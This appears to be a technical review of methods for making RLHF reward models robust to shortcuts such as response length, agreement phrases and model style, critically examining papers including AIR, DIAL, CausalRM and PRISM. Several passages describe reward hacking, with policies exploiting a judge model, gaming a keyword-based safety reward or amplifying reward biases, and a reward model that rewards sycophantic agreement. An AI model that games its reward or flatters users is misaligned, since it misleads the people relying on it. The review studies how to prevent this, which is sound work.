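An ideal model would score 0 in the first column and 100 in the second. Fein and colleagues tried to remove the direction in the models' internal representations that corresponds to agreement, but they couldn't reduce harmful agreement without losing helpful agreement or causing other problems. The reward models were also biased against expressions of doubt. Opening a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" lowered their accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

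### What do reward models memorise?

Rewriting tests require someone to think of the shortcut first. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) instead looked for properties of preference pairs that predict where a reward model succeeds or fails. For each of two datasets, they trained a small language model as a reward model 25 times, each time on a different, overlapping part of the data. Each pair was included in 20 of these runs and held out of the other five. A pair's *counterfactual memorisation* is the average probability that the model gives to the human choice after training on that pair, minus the average when the pair was held out.

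The first dataset, PRISM (unrelated to the method of that name by Ye and colleagues), contains responses from 21 language models. The identity of those models was the strongest predictor of memorisation. The reward models had learned to favour the style of certain language models, roughly the ones that people preferred overall. They had memorised the exceptions, in which people rejected a response from a favoured model, and did much worse on unseen pairs of this kind than on those they had trained on.

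In the second dataset, called Community, all the responses to a given prompt come from the same language model, so this shortcut was unavailable. The reward models did unusually badly on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education. These users did not differ from the others in their English or their topics, but nearly all had joined in a second wave of recruitment. A recruitment wave is a plausible environment for IRM, although its users may also have had different preferences.

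Length and compliance followed the same pattern as model identity. On unseen pairs, the reward models tended to give higher scores to longer, more complex responses and to those that did what the user asked. They had to memorise cases where people preferred a short answer or a refusal. Lopez-Paz describes the same pattern in classifiers trained by ERM.

The reward models also fitted pairs more closely when users had strongly preferred one response, but this hardly helped on unseen pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues consider this a waste of capacity, since subtle or controversial comparisons need memorisation more. Their results are associations and don't prove what the models use internally, and five held-out runs per pair give noisy estimates. A reduced version of the experiment with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

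### Optimising a policy shifts the data again

Training a policy makes responses more common when the reward model overrates them, whereas a classifier's errors don't affect which photographs a wildlife camera takes. With the KL penalty described earlier, the ideal policy multiplies the original probability of each response by a factor proportional to e^(r/β). Suppose a reward model gives the longer of two equally good answers an extra 0.2 and β is 0.1. The odds of the longer answer then rise by a factor of e² ≈ 7.4, so a policy that originally chose it half the time would choose it 88% of the time.

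A small bias in the reward can therefore become a large bias in the responses, a risk that *DynaCF* (2026) also describes. The shift can easily exceed the differences between the training environments. For example, two sets of annotators who differ slightly in their taste for length provide little evidence about responses far longer than any they saw. New human labels on the policy's own responses would add an environment in which length is a weaker guide to quality, but people would have to collect fresh labels as the policy changed.

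## Which invariance methods have been tried in preference learning?

Researchers have adapted several invariance methods to reward models and policies. Some penalise differences between environments, as IRM and V-REx do. Others match a model's outputs or internal features across domains or values of an attribute. One splits the internal representation into a part that can affect the reward and a part that can't. Most of the experiments also train a policy on the resulting reward.

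### Demonstrators as environments

The most direct use of IRM is in *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward from demonstrations of a task instead of from comparisons. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) treats each demonstrator as an environment. It assumes that all demonstrators pursue the same goal but have their own habits, such as a favourite route. A reward fitted to the pooled data can favour the habits of whoever supplied the most demonstrations.

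To prevent this, they add IRMv1's penalty to the usual loss. In the basic model, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to e raised to its reward, and the reward is a weighted sum of features. The penalty is the squared distance between the average features of one demonstrator's trajectories and the average that the learned reward predicts. For larger problems, they apply the penalty to a classifier that supplies the reward and learns to distinguish demonstrations from the policy's behaviour.

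Their first test used a small grid that an agent had to cross from one corner to the opposite one. The demonstrations followed three routes, in very unequal numbers. The learned reward overfitted the demonstrations without the penalty, but took the different routes into account with it. Part of this gain may simply come from averaging the penalised loss over each set of demonstrations before adding up the sets, which makes a rare route count as much as a common one. Standard methods pool all the trajectories. The WILDS team suspected a similar effect when IRM did well at detecting toxic comments.

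The second test used five simulated robots. Ovinnikov and colleagues learned a reward from ten demonstrations per robot, changed the simulation's physics (for example, the robot's body mass), and trained a new policy on the learned reward. The penalty improved the true score for all three learning algorithms they tried. As they increased the change in body mass, the penalised reward did better for three robots and no worse for the other two. But the scores are very noisy. For one robot, policies trained on the unpenalised reward scored 581 on average, with a standard deviation of 1,049, while the expert scored 3,168. They also chose the penalty weights separately for each robot, apparently by performance under the changed physics, which would mean they tuned partly on the test conditions.

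In preference learning, annotators could replace demonstrators, but some may make mistakes more often than others. If they do, IRMv1 can penalise even a correct reward model. The robot tests don't show how serious this problem is, because noise disturbed the demonstrated actions with the same 30% probability throughout.

### Closing the gap between easy and hard examples

Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, leave the reward model unchanged and apply an invariance penalty to the policy. They train the policy with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that uses a second network, the critic, to predict future rewards. They have no environment labels, so they infer two subpopulations, much as Creager and colleagues do in classification. Training alternates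 between two steps:

1. A classifier attached to the critic assigns the examples to two subpopulations so that the variance of their average returns, R₁ and R₂, is as large as possible. (A return is the total reward from a response.)
2. The policy maximises its average return minus β · Var(R₁, R₂).

They also vary the KL penalty, making it strongest for examples that probably belong to the higher-scoring subpopulation, so that the policy can change more on the difficult ones.

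The experiments used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and two sets of human preferences, one from Anthropic comparing answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and one comparing summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared each version's responses with those of a policy trained by PPO with an ordinary KL penalty. The table gives the percentage of these comparisons that each version won and lost. The rest were ties.

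| Version | Harmful requests, won / lost | Helpfulness, won / lost | Summaries, won / lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 40.4 / 25.9 | 29.5 / 6.7 | 34.1 / 17.7 |
| Variance penalty only | 35.2 / 28.5 | 24.6 / 9.2 | 31.3 / 22.9 |
| Varying KL penalty only | 31.1 / 30.1 | 23.4 / 19.5 | 29.3 / 24.4 |

Most of the gain came from the variance penalty. Human judges gave similar verdicts on the full method. It won more often than it lost against DPO on helpfulness (33.2% to 13.9%) and on summaries, but the two were level on harmful requests. Its win rate mostly rose on prompts from other sources.

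These results show that the policy is better, but not that it relies less on shortcuts. The returns come from the reward model, so if that model overrates long answers, the policy can satisfy the penalty by writing long answers to easy and hard prompts alike. The inferred subpopulations differ in how high the policy scores, and that difference may be unrelated to any shortcut.

Comparing rewards across prompts is also difficult, because the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't change if every response to a coding question gets an extra 3 points. Such an offset would make the policy look much better at coding than at other tasks. The classifier searches for such gaps. Since the policy can't remove the offset, it can only close the gap by doing better on the other prompts or worse on the coding questions.

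### When some rewards are more reliable than others

In *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) start from the possibility that a model can close a gap between environments by getting worse. They want a model to treat the same underlying request in the same way whatever its wording. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request should also refuse it inside a role-play. Their environments are the different forms of a request, which they call contexts. In some, such as multiple-choice questions, a program can check the answer. In open-ended contexts, another language model gives the reward, and its judgments are less reliable and easier to exploit.

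V-REx treats all contexts alike. With two contexts, its objective is

½(R₁ + R₂) + (λ/4)(R₁ − R₂)²,

where R₁ and R₂ are the average losses, here the negative rewards. Suppose λ is 10 and the loss is 0.1 on multiple-choice questions and 0.5 on open-ended ones. The objective is then 0.7. If the model gets worse at multiple choice until its loss there is 0.4, and nothing else changes, the objective falls to 0.475. Wang, Yao and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, such a harmful direction exists whenever λ is larger than 1 divided by the gap, which is 2.5 in this example.

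Their method, Anchor Invariance Regularization (AIR), uses the checkable contexts as anchors. Its penalty is

(R_open − R_anchor)²,

but the gradient calculation treats R_anchor as a constant. The penalty can therefore change behaviour in the open-ended context without directly rewarding the model for doing worse on the anchor. Training on one context may still affect the other, since both use the same network. If open-ended rewards rise above the anchor's, the penalty pushes them down again, which should discourage a policy from exploiting the judge. An honest improvement above the anchor's level would meet the same resistance.

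The tests covered harmful requests, moral dilemmas and school maths problems. Wang, Yao and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-14B with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt, and gave every method the same sets of prompts. The table shows results on prompts constructed differently from the training prompts. The first number is ordinary accuracy in per cent, and the second is the percentage of problems the model handled correctly in every context.

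| Training | Safety | Moral dilemmas | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 73.0 / 13.7 | 62.7 / 14.7 | 82.3 / 40.7 |
| GRPO with V-REx | 62.3 / 8.8 | 53.1 / 3.7 | 83.2 / 42.5 |
| GRPO with AIR | 88.2 / 60.8 | 80.7 / 47.8 | 88.5 / 61.1 |

As the theory predicts, V-REx worsened results on safety and moral dilemmas, where many answers need a judge, but not on maths, where a program can check most answers. AIR was much better on all three, although with a second algorithm, GSPO, it lowered the share of maths problems solved in every context from 54.9% to 51.3%.

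A further test used a deliberately useless open-ended safety reward, a simple rule that gave full marks to any answer with a phrase such as "I am sorry". Policies trained with and without AIR both learned to satisfy the rule. According to a strict judge, the policy trained with AIR had also largely learned to behave safely, but the one trained without it had not.

Wang, Yao and colleagues do not state the weight of the V-REx penalty. Since the harm depends on that weight, the comparison may reflect one setting of V-REx more than the method itself. AIR also requires a checkable version of each problem, which is easy to write for arithmetic but much harder for questions of tone or length that have no answer key. The experiments used no human preference pairs or reward model trained on them.

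### Matching two domains

People may have labelled many preference pairs in English but none in Korean. DIAL, the method that Wu and Choudhury (2025) propose in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, trains a reward model on labelled pairs from such a source domain and unlabelled responses from the target domain. Its loss has two parts:

Bradley-Terry loss on the source pairs + distance between source and target embeddings.

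An embedding is the language model's internal representation of a prompt and response. The distance is the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance the points of one distribution would have to move to turn it into the other. A small network, the critic, estimates this distance, and the language model learns to reduce it.

Wu and Choudhury used Gemma-2b, a model with 2 billion parameters, in four kinds of transfer. The last column of the table shows what a reward model achieves when it has target labels.

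| Source and target | Measure | Source labels only | DIAL | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | Accuracy | 0.621 | 0.661 | 0.66 |
| Formal text to ordinary internet posts | Accuracy | 0.671 | 0.703 | 0.73 |
| Ten labelled safety examples to a full dataset | Accuracy | 0.845 | 0.920 | 1.00 |
| Short argument fragments to whole essays | Rank correlation with human scores | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

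In the language test, DIAL did as well without target labels as an ordinary reward model did with them. But the target texts were machine translations of the same kind of Reddit answers, so the link between content and preference was the same in both domains. The essays differed much more from their source, and there DIAL did far worse than the model with target labels. Two simpler baselines, which add a text-prediction loss, had slightly higher rank correlations than DIAL (0.558 and 0.562).

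One small experiment tested a shortcut directly by asking for the odd one out among five foods, four from one category and one from another. If the four are always fruits in the source data, the rule "pick the one that isn't a fruit" works perfectly there but fails when the four are vegetables. A reward model trained only on the source data often did no better than chance (20%) on other categories. DIAL, which also used unlabelled target examples, did much better.

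Wu and Choudhury support the method with a bound. If the reward changes by at most K times the distance between two inputs, then

target error ≤ source error + (K/2) · W,

where the error is the average probability that the model gives to the wrong preference and W is the Wasserstein distance between the source and target data. As stated, W concerns the data themselves, which training doesn't change. Training reduces the distance between embeddings, and embeddings can match while preferences are reversed. Suppose each embedding is a single number, and chosen source responses are at 1 and rejected ones at 0. If chosen target responses are at 0 and rejected ones at 1, the two distributions are identical, but a reward model that is right about every source pair is wrong about every target pair. Wu and Choudhury acknowledge that DIAL can find a shortcut of this kind, and suggest more varied target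 data as a remedy.

They also tried DIAL during PPO, on prompts that a model should either answer or refuse. After each round of training, they treated the policy's latest responses as the target domain and adapted the reward model to them. The policy improved faster than with a fixed reward model and did better on held-out prompts. This is a promising way to handle the shift that optimisation causes, because it requires no new human labels, but the evidence is a single small test.

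It also has a potential problem as the policy improves. The source data contain equal numbers of chosen and rejected responses. If 90% of the policy's responses are good, the two distributions can match exactly only if four in nine of those good responses have embeddings like those of rejected ones. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't prevent this, because it applies only to the source pairs. The same problem arises in classification when environments differ in their share of positive labels.

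### Equal rewards at every length

Instead of comparing domains, a trainer can compare rewards across the values of a known shortcut. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, do this with MMD, the kernel-based distance between distributions. They sort the responses into bins, for example by length, and minimise

Bradley-Terry loss + λ · Σ MMD(rewards in bin m, rewards in bin m′),

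where the sum runs over all pairs of bins. The unconditional version compares all the responses in each bin. The conditional version compares chosen responses only with chosen ones and rejected responses only with rejected ones. Following Veitch and colleagues, they derive the unconditional version from a causal graph in which the shortcut directly influences the human label. They tested the conditional version as well.

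The team tested four shortcuts. For each one, they fine-tuned Llama-3 8B, trained a reward model and then trained a policy with PPO. The table gives some of the results for the policies. Bias should be close to zero, and a lower discrimination score is better.

| Test | Measure | Ordinary reward model | Unconditional MMD | Conditional MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement phrase | Prompts with the phrase in all 50 responses (%) | 92.7 | 62.6 | 19.8 |
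| Yelp reviews that mention price | Bias towards "positive" | 18.9 | 6.9 | 0.5 |
| IMDB film reviews | Accuracy when the concept is present (%) | 73.9 | 88.0 | 57.6 |
| Questions about people of different age, race and gender | Discrimination score | 0.121 | 0.058 | 0.084 |

For length, Wang, Zhao and colleagues plotted the win rates of many runs. Both versions outperformed an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. As λ increased, the reward model also ranked shorter responses higher.

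In the first test, the phrase "Yes, you are right." opened the chosen response in 80% of pairs and the rejected response in the other 20%. As in the film example, the unconditional version would therefore penalise even an ideal reward model that ignored the phrase. This probably explains why the conditional version did better.

This test is a weak measure of flattery, however. In the prompt template, the user always suggests the correct answer, so "Yes, you are right." is true. The score also counts a prompt only if all 50 responses contained the phrase. If every response had the same independent chance of containing it, a score of 19.8% would mean a chance of about 97% per response, and the ordinary model's 92.7% would mean about 99.8%. Prompts differ, so the true improvement may be larger, but the score alone doesn't show that the policy rarely used the phrase.

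The review tests turn sentiment classification into preference pairs, with the correct label as the chosen response and the incorrect one as the rejected response. Neither version was reliably better in these tests. On the IMDB reviews, the conditional version reduced the bias most but was 16 points less accurate than the ordinary reward model. The unconditional version was the most accurate but left much of the bias. Wang, Zhao and colleagues leave the reasons for this trade-off to future work.

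This penalty has another problem with preference data, because it compares rewards across prompts while the Bradley-Terry loss compares them only within a prompt. Suppose factual questions have answers of 50 and 100 words, and essay questions have answers of 300 and 400 words. A reward model gives the longer answer in each pair a reward of 1 and the shorter one 0. With two bins, divided at 200 words, half the rewards in each bin are 1 and half are 0. The unconditional MMD is therefore zero, although the reward model always prefers the longer answer. Four bins would reveal the bias in this example, but finer bins contain fewer examples, which makes the penalty noisier. For the discrimination test, Wang, Zhao and colleagues used 60 bins, which form 1,770 pairs, after merging similar demographic terms to keep training stable.

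### Splitting the representation

The MMD penalty requires someone to name the shortcut and measure it. *CausalRM*, from Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, is meant to work without this information. An encoder turns the language model's representation of a prompt and response into two lists of numbers, a "causal" part with 128 entries and a "non-causal" part with 512. The reward is a linear function of the causal part alone. Besides the Bradley-Terry loss, the training objective has three kinds of terms:

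- Penalties on the amount of information in each part, similar to the information bottleneck used with IRM.
- A reconstruction loss, which requires the two parts together to preserve the original representation.
- An adversarial term. A second reward head learns to predict preferences from the non-causal part, while the encoder learns to make those predictions fail.

Yang and colleagues tested the reward models on maths problems and on dialogue. For one dialogue test, they added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in the training data before 80% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones. At test time, each response had a 30% chance of starting with the phrase, whether it was chosen or rejected. The baselines included the MMD penalty and ODIN, which trains separate reward heads for quality and length. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each reward model ranked correctly.

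| Reward model | Maths, familiar datasets | Maths, new datasets | Dialogue with the phrase, familiar datasets | Dialogue with the phrase, new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9 | 83.0 | 59.2 | 53.9 |
| ODIN | 68.8 | 83.2 | 66.7 | 57.5 |
| MMD | 69.3 | 83.6 | 67.1 | 57.9 |
| CausalRM | 70.1 | 85.6 | 70.6 | 61.2 |

CausalRM was the most accurate in every column, although ODIN and the MMD penalty used information about the shortcut. CausalRM's average reward also varied less with the length of a maths answer. Its standard deviation across length bins was 0.03, compared with 0.09 for the MMD penalty and 0.12 for ODIN.

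A reward model could show low variation simply by being insensitive to everything, so Yang and colleagues also tested a change that should lower the reward. They replaced only the final answer in correct solutions with a wrong one. CausalRM lowered the reward in 86% of cases, and the ordinary reward model did so in 65%.

Training with CausalRM also improved the policies. After PPO, the CausalRM policy solved 74.0% of familiar maths problems and 89.6% of new ones, compared with 67.8% and 83.1% for the policy trained with the ordinary reward model. The best of the main baselines, a contrastive method called GoalRM, reached 72.5% and 88.5%. In dialogues from new datasets, the CausalRM policy won 51.3% of comparisons with the ordinary reward model's policy and lost 16.1%. One language model judged these comparisons, and two others gave similar verdicts.

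It is less clear why the method works. A shortcut predicts preferences in the training data, so the adversarial term removes it from the non-causal part, while the reconstruction loss discourages the encoder from discarding it altogether. Together they push the shortcut into the causal part, where it can affect the reward. In the dialogue test, the phrase alone identified the chosen response about 80% of the time, counting ties as half, while CausalRM trained without the phrase was right about 72% of the time. The training objective should therefore have led the model to use the phrase, yet the model's accuracy fell by only 1.7 points when the phrase became uninformative.

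The information penalty on the causal part does not seem to explain this, since removing it lowered accuracy on the familiar dialogue datasets by only 0.5 points, compared with 6.7 points for removing the corresponding penalty on the non-causal part. The result is good evidence about this phrase in these datasets, but without a clear mechanism, it is hard to predict which other shortcuts CausalRM would ignore.

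Yang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the learned features contain the same information as the true causal ones. The conditions include several environments that differ enough in their spurious features, and learned features that have the same distribution in every environment. The training objective doesn't use environment labels or compare environments, so nothing ensures that the trained model meets the second condition. As with inferred environments, the pooled data alone may not show which features are spurious.

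### Missing baselines and policy tests

None of these six papers' main comparisons include a reward model trained on human preference pairs with IRMv1, V-REx or Group DRO. Ovinnikov and colleagues apply IRMv1's penalty to demonstrations, and Wang, Yao and colleagues apply V-REx to rewards from programs and a judge model. The papers therefore do not show whether the newer methods outperform the standard ones on preference data. The choice of baselines matters because, in classification, much of the apparent advantage of such methods disappeared when they were compared with a carefully tuned ERM baseline.

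All six studies trained policies, but they differ in how closely they examined the reward model itself.

| Study | Information used besides the rewards, demonstrations or preferences | Tests of the reward model | Tests of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovinnikov and colleagues | Who gave each demonstration | Inspection of the learned rewards on a grid | Five simulated robots |
| Zheng and colleagues | None | None | Dialogue and summaries |
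| Wang, Yao and colleagues | Checkable versions of each problem | None | Safety, moral dilemmas and maths |
| Wu and Choudhury | Unlabelled target data | Four kinds of transfer and a shortcut test | One small test |
| Wang, Zhao and colleagues | The value of the shortcut | Ranking of responses by length | Four shortcuts |
| Yang and colleagues | None | Accuracy, length and an added phrase | Maths and dialogue |

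A reward model's accuracy on fixed pairs can be a poor predictor of how well a policy trained on it performs. One of Yang and colleagues' baselines, InfoRM, applies an information bottleneck without splitting the representation. On familiar maths datasets, it ranked 66.1% of pairs correctly, 1.8 points below the ordinary reward model. But the policy trained on it solved 48.0% of the problems, compared with 67.8% for the policy trained on the ordinary reward model and 66.9% before any reinforcement learning. During training, the InfoRM policy increasingly produced incomplete solutions without a final answer in the required format, and InfoRM's rewards diverged from the true scores.

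## Do group-invariant kernels make reward models more robust?

Ye and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) extended group-invariant kernels to preference data with PRISM (Preference-based Reward Invariance for Shortcut Mitigation), which trains a reward model to ignore several shortcuts at once, such as length, tone and flattery. The model scored slightly higher than earlier reward models on two standard benchmarks. However, PRISM's loss doesn't contain a group-invariant kernel, so these scores are weak evidence that such kernels make reward models more robust.

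### The theory behind PRISM

In their theory, Ye and colleagues treat each response as an underlying answer altered by shortcut operations, such as lengthening it or making its tone more positive. They assume that these operations form a compact transformation group and preserve inner products. All the versions of an answer that differ only in their shortcuts then form an orbit, and a robust reward model should give them the same reward.

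To compare orbits, they use the Haar-integration kernel, which averages an ordinary kernel over all transformed versions of both responses. Nobody can compute that average for text, so they use the random features of Mroueh and colleagues, which compare each response with transformed templates. Their first theorem restates the earlier guarantee for these features. The mathematics is the same as for images, but they add the assumption that edits to a text behave like rotations of an image.

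### The loss that PRISM minimises

The loss adds two terms to the Bradley-Terry loss. Both use a score Φⱼ(x, y) for each shortcut j, such as the number of characters in the response. The first term compares the scores of the two responses in a pair:

K = Σⱼ αⱼ · exp(−(Φⱼ(x, y⁺) − Φⱼ(x, y⁻))² / ωⱼ²).

Each term in the sum is a Gaussian kernel with width ωⱼ, and the weights αⱼ are non-negative and add up to 1. K equals 1 if the two responses have identical scores and is close to 0 if they differ greatly on every shortcut.

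The second term looks at all the responses in a training batch together:

R = Σⱼ corr(r, Φⱼ)²,

where corr is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the rewards and the shortcut scores. With Δ for the reward margin, the full loss is

average of −log σ(Δ − λ₁K) + λ₂R.

Both λ₁ and λ₂ rise from 0.01 to 0.1 during the first half of training and then fall to 0.06. Ye and colleagues did not specifically tune these weights. This counts in PRISM's favour, because many of IRM's best results depended on a λ chosen with data from the shifted distribution.

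### How PRISM measures the shortcuts

A program computes the simplest scores. Length is the number of characters, and lexical diversity is the number of different words divided by the total, so "the cow saw the camel" scores 0.8. GPT-4o rates each response from 0 to 10 on other attributes, including creativity, helpfulness, tone, and how much the response agrees with or flatters the user. Tone here means how formal the text is, not the positive or negative tone mentioned in the theory.

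If a call to GPT-4o fails, a score based on counting certain expressions replaces its rating. The flattery score, for instance, starts at 5, gains half a point for each expression such as "absolutely" or "I agree", and loses half a point for each "however" or "actually".

The paper is unclear about which scores the final reward model used. One passage lists length, lexical diversity, flattery, creativity and helpfulness, another adds sentiment, and the analysis of the results uses tone.

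Ye and colleagues describe PRISM as working without extra attribute annotations, but GPT-4o labels the shortcuts in place of human annotators. The training data contain about 796,000 pairs from eight public datasets, so three ratings for each response could take nearly 4.8 million calls. They acknowledge that these ratings can be costly and that the method benefits from knowing the shortcuts in advance.

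### From the theory to the loss

Working through the published formulas reveals several reasons why the theory does not carry over to the loss. The paper does not discuss them.

Lengthening a text cannot be an operation in a transformation group, because every operation in such a group has an inverse that works on every input. Deleting the last sentence has no inverse, since texts that differ only in their last sentence become identical. Adding a fixed sentence can be reversed only on texts that end with it. Repeated lengthening also never leads back to the original text, so there is no uniform distribution to average over. And if lengthening preserved inner products, adding a paragraph to two responses would have to leave the distance between them unchanged.

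Rewriting by a language model doesn't solve this, because reversing a rewrite may not restore the original text, as the RATE experiments showed.

The kernel in the loss is not invariant to the shortcuts either. Suppose length is the only shortcut and the width is 100 words. Two responses of 200 words each have a kernel value of 1. If someone expands one of them to 300 words, the value falls to e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37, whereas a group-invariant kernel would not change. The kernel in the loss is instead unaffected by edits that leave the shortcut scores the same, such as replacing a correct answer with a wrong one of equal length. Training uses no templates or sampled operations, because the shortcut scores replace the random features.

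PRISM also uses its kernel differently from a standard kernel method, which is invariant because it builds its predictor out of kernel values. PRISM's reward model is an ordinary language model that outputs a reward, and the kernel K appears only in the loss, where it acts as a margin, an amount by which the chosen response's reward should exceed the other's. K is computed from shortcut scores that come from the text, so it does not depend on the reward model's parameters, and the gradient of the loss cannot make it more or less invariant.

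A truly group-invariant kernel would be harmful in this role. It would be largest for two versions of the same answer, so the loss would require a bigger difference in reward between responses that should have equal rewards. The margin makes more sense with PRISM's kernel, which is largest when the two responses match in length, tone and so on. In such pairs, the listed shortcuts can't explain the human choice.

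But the margin has only a small effect. In ordinary Bradley-Terry training, the gradient for a pair is proportional to σ(−Δ). PRISM changes this to σ(λ₁K − Δ), which is larger by a factor of at most e^(λ₁K). When λ₁ is at its maximum of 0.1, a pair with identical shortcut scores (K = 1) counts at most about 10.5% more than in ordinary training, and about 5% more if its reward margin Δ is 0. At the end of training, when λ₁ is 0.06, the limit is about 6%.

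The margin also doesn't depend on which response the shortcut favours. Ye and colleagues describe it as subtracting the effect of the shortcut, but the effect of a preference for length would be positive when the chosen response is longer and negative when it is shorter. K squares the difference in length, so it has the same value in both cases and gives no extra weight to the pairs that contradict the shortcut.

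Training also adjusts the weights αⱼ. Because a lower K means a lower loss, training shifts weight towards whichever shortcut differs most between the two responses, whether or not the reward model relies on it. The weights may hardly move in practice, since the learning rate is only 2 × 10⁻⁶.

### What the correlation penalty can remove

If the kernel term has so little effect, any reduction in shortcut use probably comes mostly from the correlation penalty. This penalty is more closely related to the kernel measures of dependence than to transformation groups. A squared correlation is HSIC with linear kernels, divided by the variances of the two variables. Like linear HSIC, it can therefore be zero even when medium-length answers get the highest rewards.

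Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, make the same criticism of earlier methods that penalise Pearson correlations. They instead penalise mutual information, which is zero only if two variables are independent. In their method, a second network learns to predict how the two responses differ in an attribute such as length, using the reward model's internal representations of both. The reward model then learns to make the true difference no easier to predict than the differences from other pairs in the batch. They tested this on length, flattery and formatting, and found that it outperformed earlier debiasing methods. Their estimate is a reliable upper limit on the mutual information only if the second network predicts well.

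Like the MMD penalty on reward models, PRISM's penalty pools responses to different prompts. Take the earlier example with factual answers of 50 and 100 words and essays of 300 and 400 words, where the longer answer in each pair gets a reward of 1 and the shorter one 0. The correlation between length and reward over the four answers is 0.26. Lowering both essay rewards by 3/11, or about 0.27, makes the correlation exactly zero. This shift does not change the reward margin within either pair, so the model still always prefers the longer answer. It also does not change the Bradley-Terry loss, so it may be an easy way to satisfy the penalty during training.

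In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note this sensitivity to shifts between prompts and recommend a centred measure that removes it. They also found a real example of a misleading pooled correlation when they re-examined a published method that corrects rewards for length after training. On AlpacaEval, a collection of user instructions, the correction lowered the average size of the pooled correlation from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models. But among responses to the same prompt, four of the models now favoured shorter answers, and for three of those the correlation was stronger than before the correction. On school maths problems, all five still favoured longer answers, four of them more strongly than before.

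Another problem is that one of the penalised attributes is helpfulness. GPT-4o judges how helpful and informative a response is, and several of the training datasets contain human judgments of helpfulness. Penalising the correlation between reward and this attribute therefore conflicts with the training labels. The damage is limited because the penalty is weak. With λ₂ at 0.1, a correlation of 0.5 adds only 0.025 to the loss, compared with a Bradley-Terry loss of 0.69 for a model that guesses. A larger λ₂ would require dropping helpfulness, and probably creativity too, since creativity is part of what people want for many requests.

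### What the risk bound assumes

Ye and colleagues also prove a bound on the expected loss. It reads

E(r*) ≤ lowest E(r) in the class + (4LC/√N)·(1 + √log(1/δ)) + λ₁LC·(2/√m + 2/√|G| + 2/n) + λ₂LC·√(m·log(N/δ)/N),

and holds with probability at least 1 − 3δ. Here N is the number of training pairs, L limits how steeply the loss can change, C limits the size of the reward function, and |G| and n are the numbers of sampled operations and thresholds. The symbol m means the number of templates in the theory but the number of shortcuts in the loss.

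The bound assumes that the reward function can be built from the kernel and has size at most C. With a Haar-integration kernel, all such functions would be invariant. But with the kernel in PRISM's loss, they depend on a response only through its shortcut scores, so they are the reward models that PRISM is supposed to avoid. The reward model in the experiments is a fine-tuned Llama model, and nothing suggests that it belongs to either class of functions.

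The bound also doesn't show that PRISM's two terms help, because both add to the right-hand side, which is smallest when λ₁ and λ₂ are zero. The expected loss is over new data from the training distribution, so the bound gives no guarantee about data in which a shortcut no longer works. The proof also defines r* as the function in the class with the lowest expected loss, which makes the inequality true by definition. Ye and colleagues presumably meant the inequality to apply to the trained reward model.

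These objections concern the explanation of PRISM, and the method could still work in practice.

### Results on reward-model benchmarks

RewardBench tests reward models on preference pairs in four categories, including "Chat Hard", which contains conversations in which the better answer is hard to recognise. The table compares PRISM with three other reward models based on Llama-3 8B. RLHFlow is an ordinary Bradley-Terry model from the project that assembled PRISM's training data. SSRM adds the model's own labels for unlabelled pairs, and GRM regularises the model's internal representations.

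| Reward model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 84.7 |
| SSRM | 98.6 | 65.3 | 88.8 | 92.0 | 86.2 |
| GRM | 98.6 | 67.8 | 89.4 | 92.3 | 87.0 |
| PRISM | 98.7 | 68.3 | 91.1 | 93.1 | 87.8 |

PRISM beat RLHFlow by 3.1 points. Of the paper's comparisons, this one comes closest to isolating the effect of the loss, although other details of training may have differed. PRISM also beat GRM, which has no list of shortcuts and needs no ratings from GPT-4o, by 0.8 points.

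RM-Bench is more relevant to shortcuts because it varies style and correctness separately. Each correct and incorrect answer appears in three styles, from a concise version to a detailed one with formatting. The correct answer has the more elaborate style on the easy split, the styles match on the normal split, and the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style on the hard split. A reward model that ignored style would do equally well on all three. The second-to-last column of the table gives the difference between the easy and hard splits.

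| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus hard | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 84.0 | 73.2 | 53.0 | 31.0 | 70.0 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 84.6 | 72.2 | 50.2 | 34.4 | 69.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 42.4 | 70.1 |
| PRISM (Llama-3.1-8B) | 90.6 | 76.3 | 46.9 | 43.7 | 71.0 |

PRISM had the highest average of the 13 models compared and the highest accuracy on the normal split. But five other models were more accurate on the hard split, where PRISM scored the incorrect answer higher more than half the time. The gap between its accuracy on the easy and hard splits was slightly larger than Skywork's and much larger than URM's. By this measure, PRISM depends on style about as much as Skywork does, and its lead comes from the pairs on which style helps or makes no difference.

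Compared with Skywork, PRISM gained 1.6 points on RM-Bench's easy split and 0.3 on the hard one. A successful correction would be expected to produce a different pattern. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) divides part of RewardBench by whether the preferred response is the longer or the shorter one, and reports that two existing length corrections often raised accuracy where it was shorter and lowered accuracy where it was longer. However, PRISM and Skywork were trained on different data, and the PRISM paper doesn't give RM-Bench accuracy for a Bradley-Terry model trained on PRISM's data, so these figures don't show how much of the difference is due to the loss.

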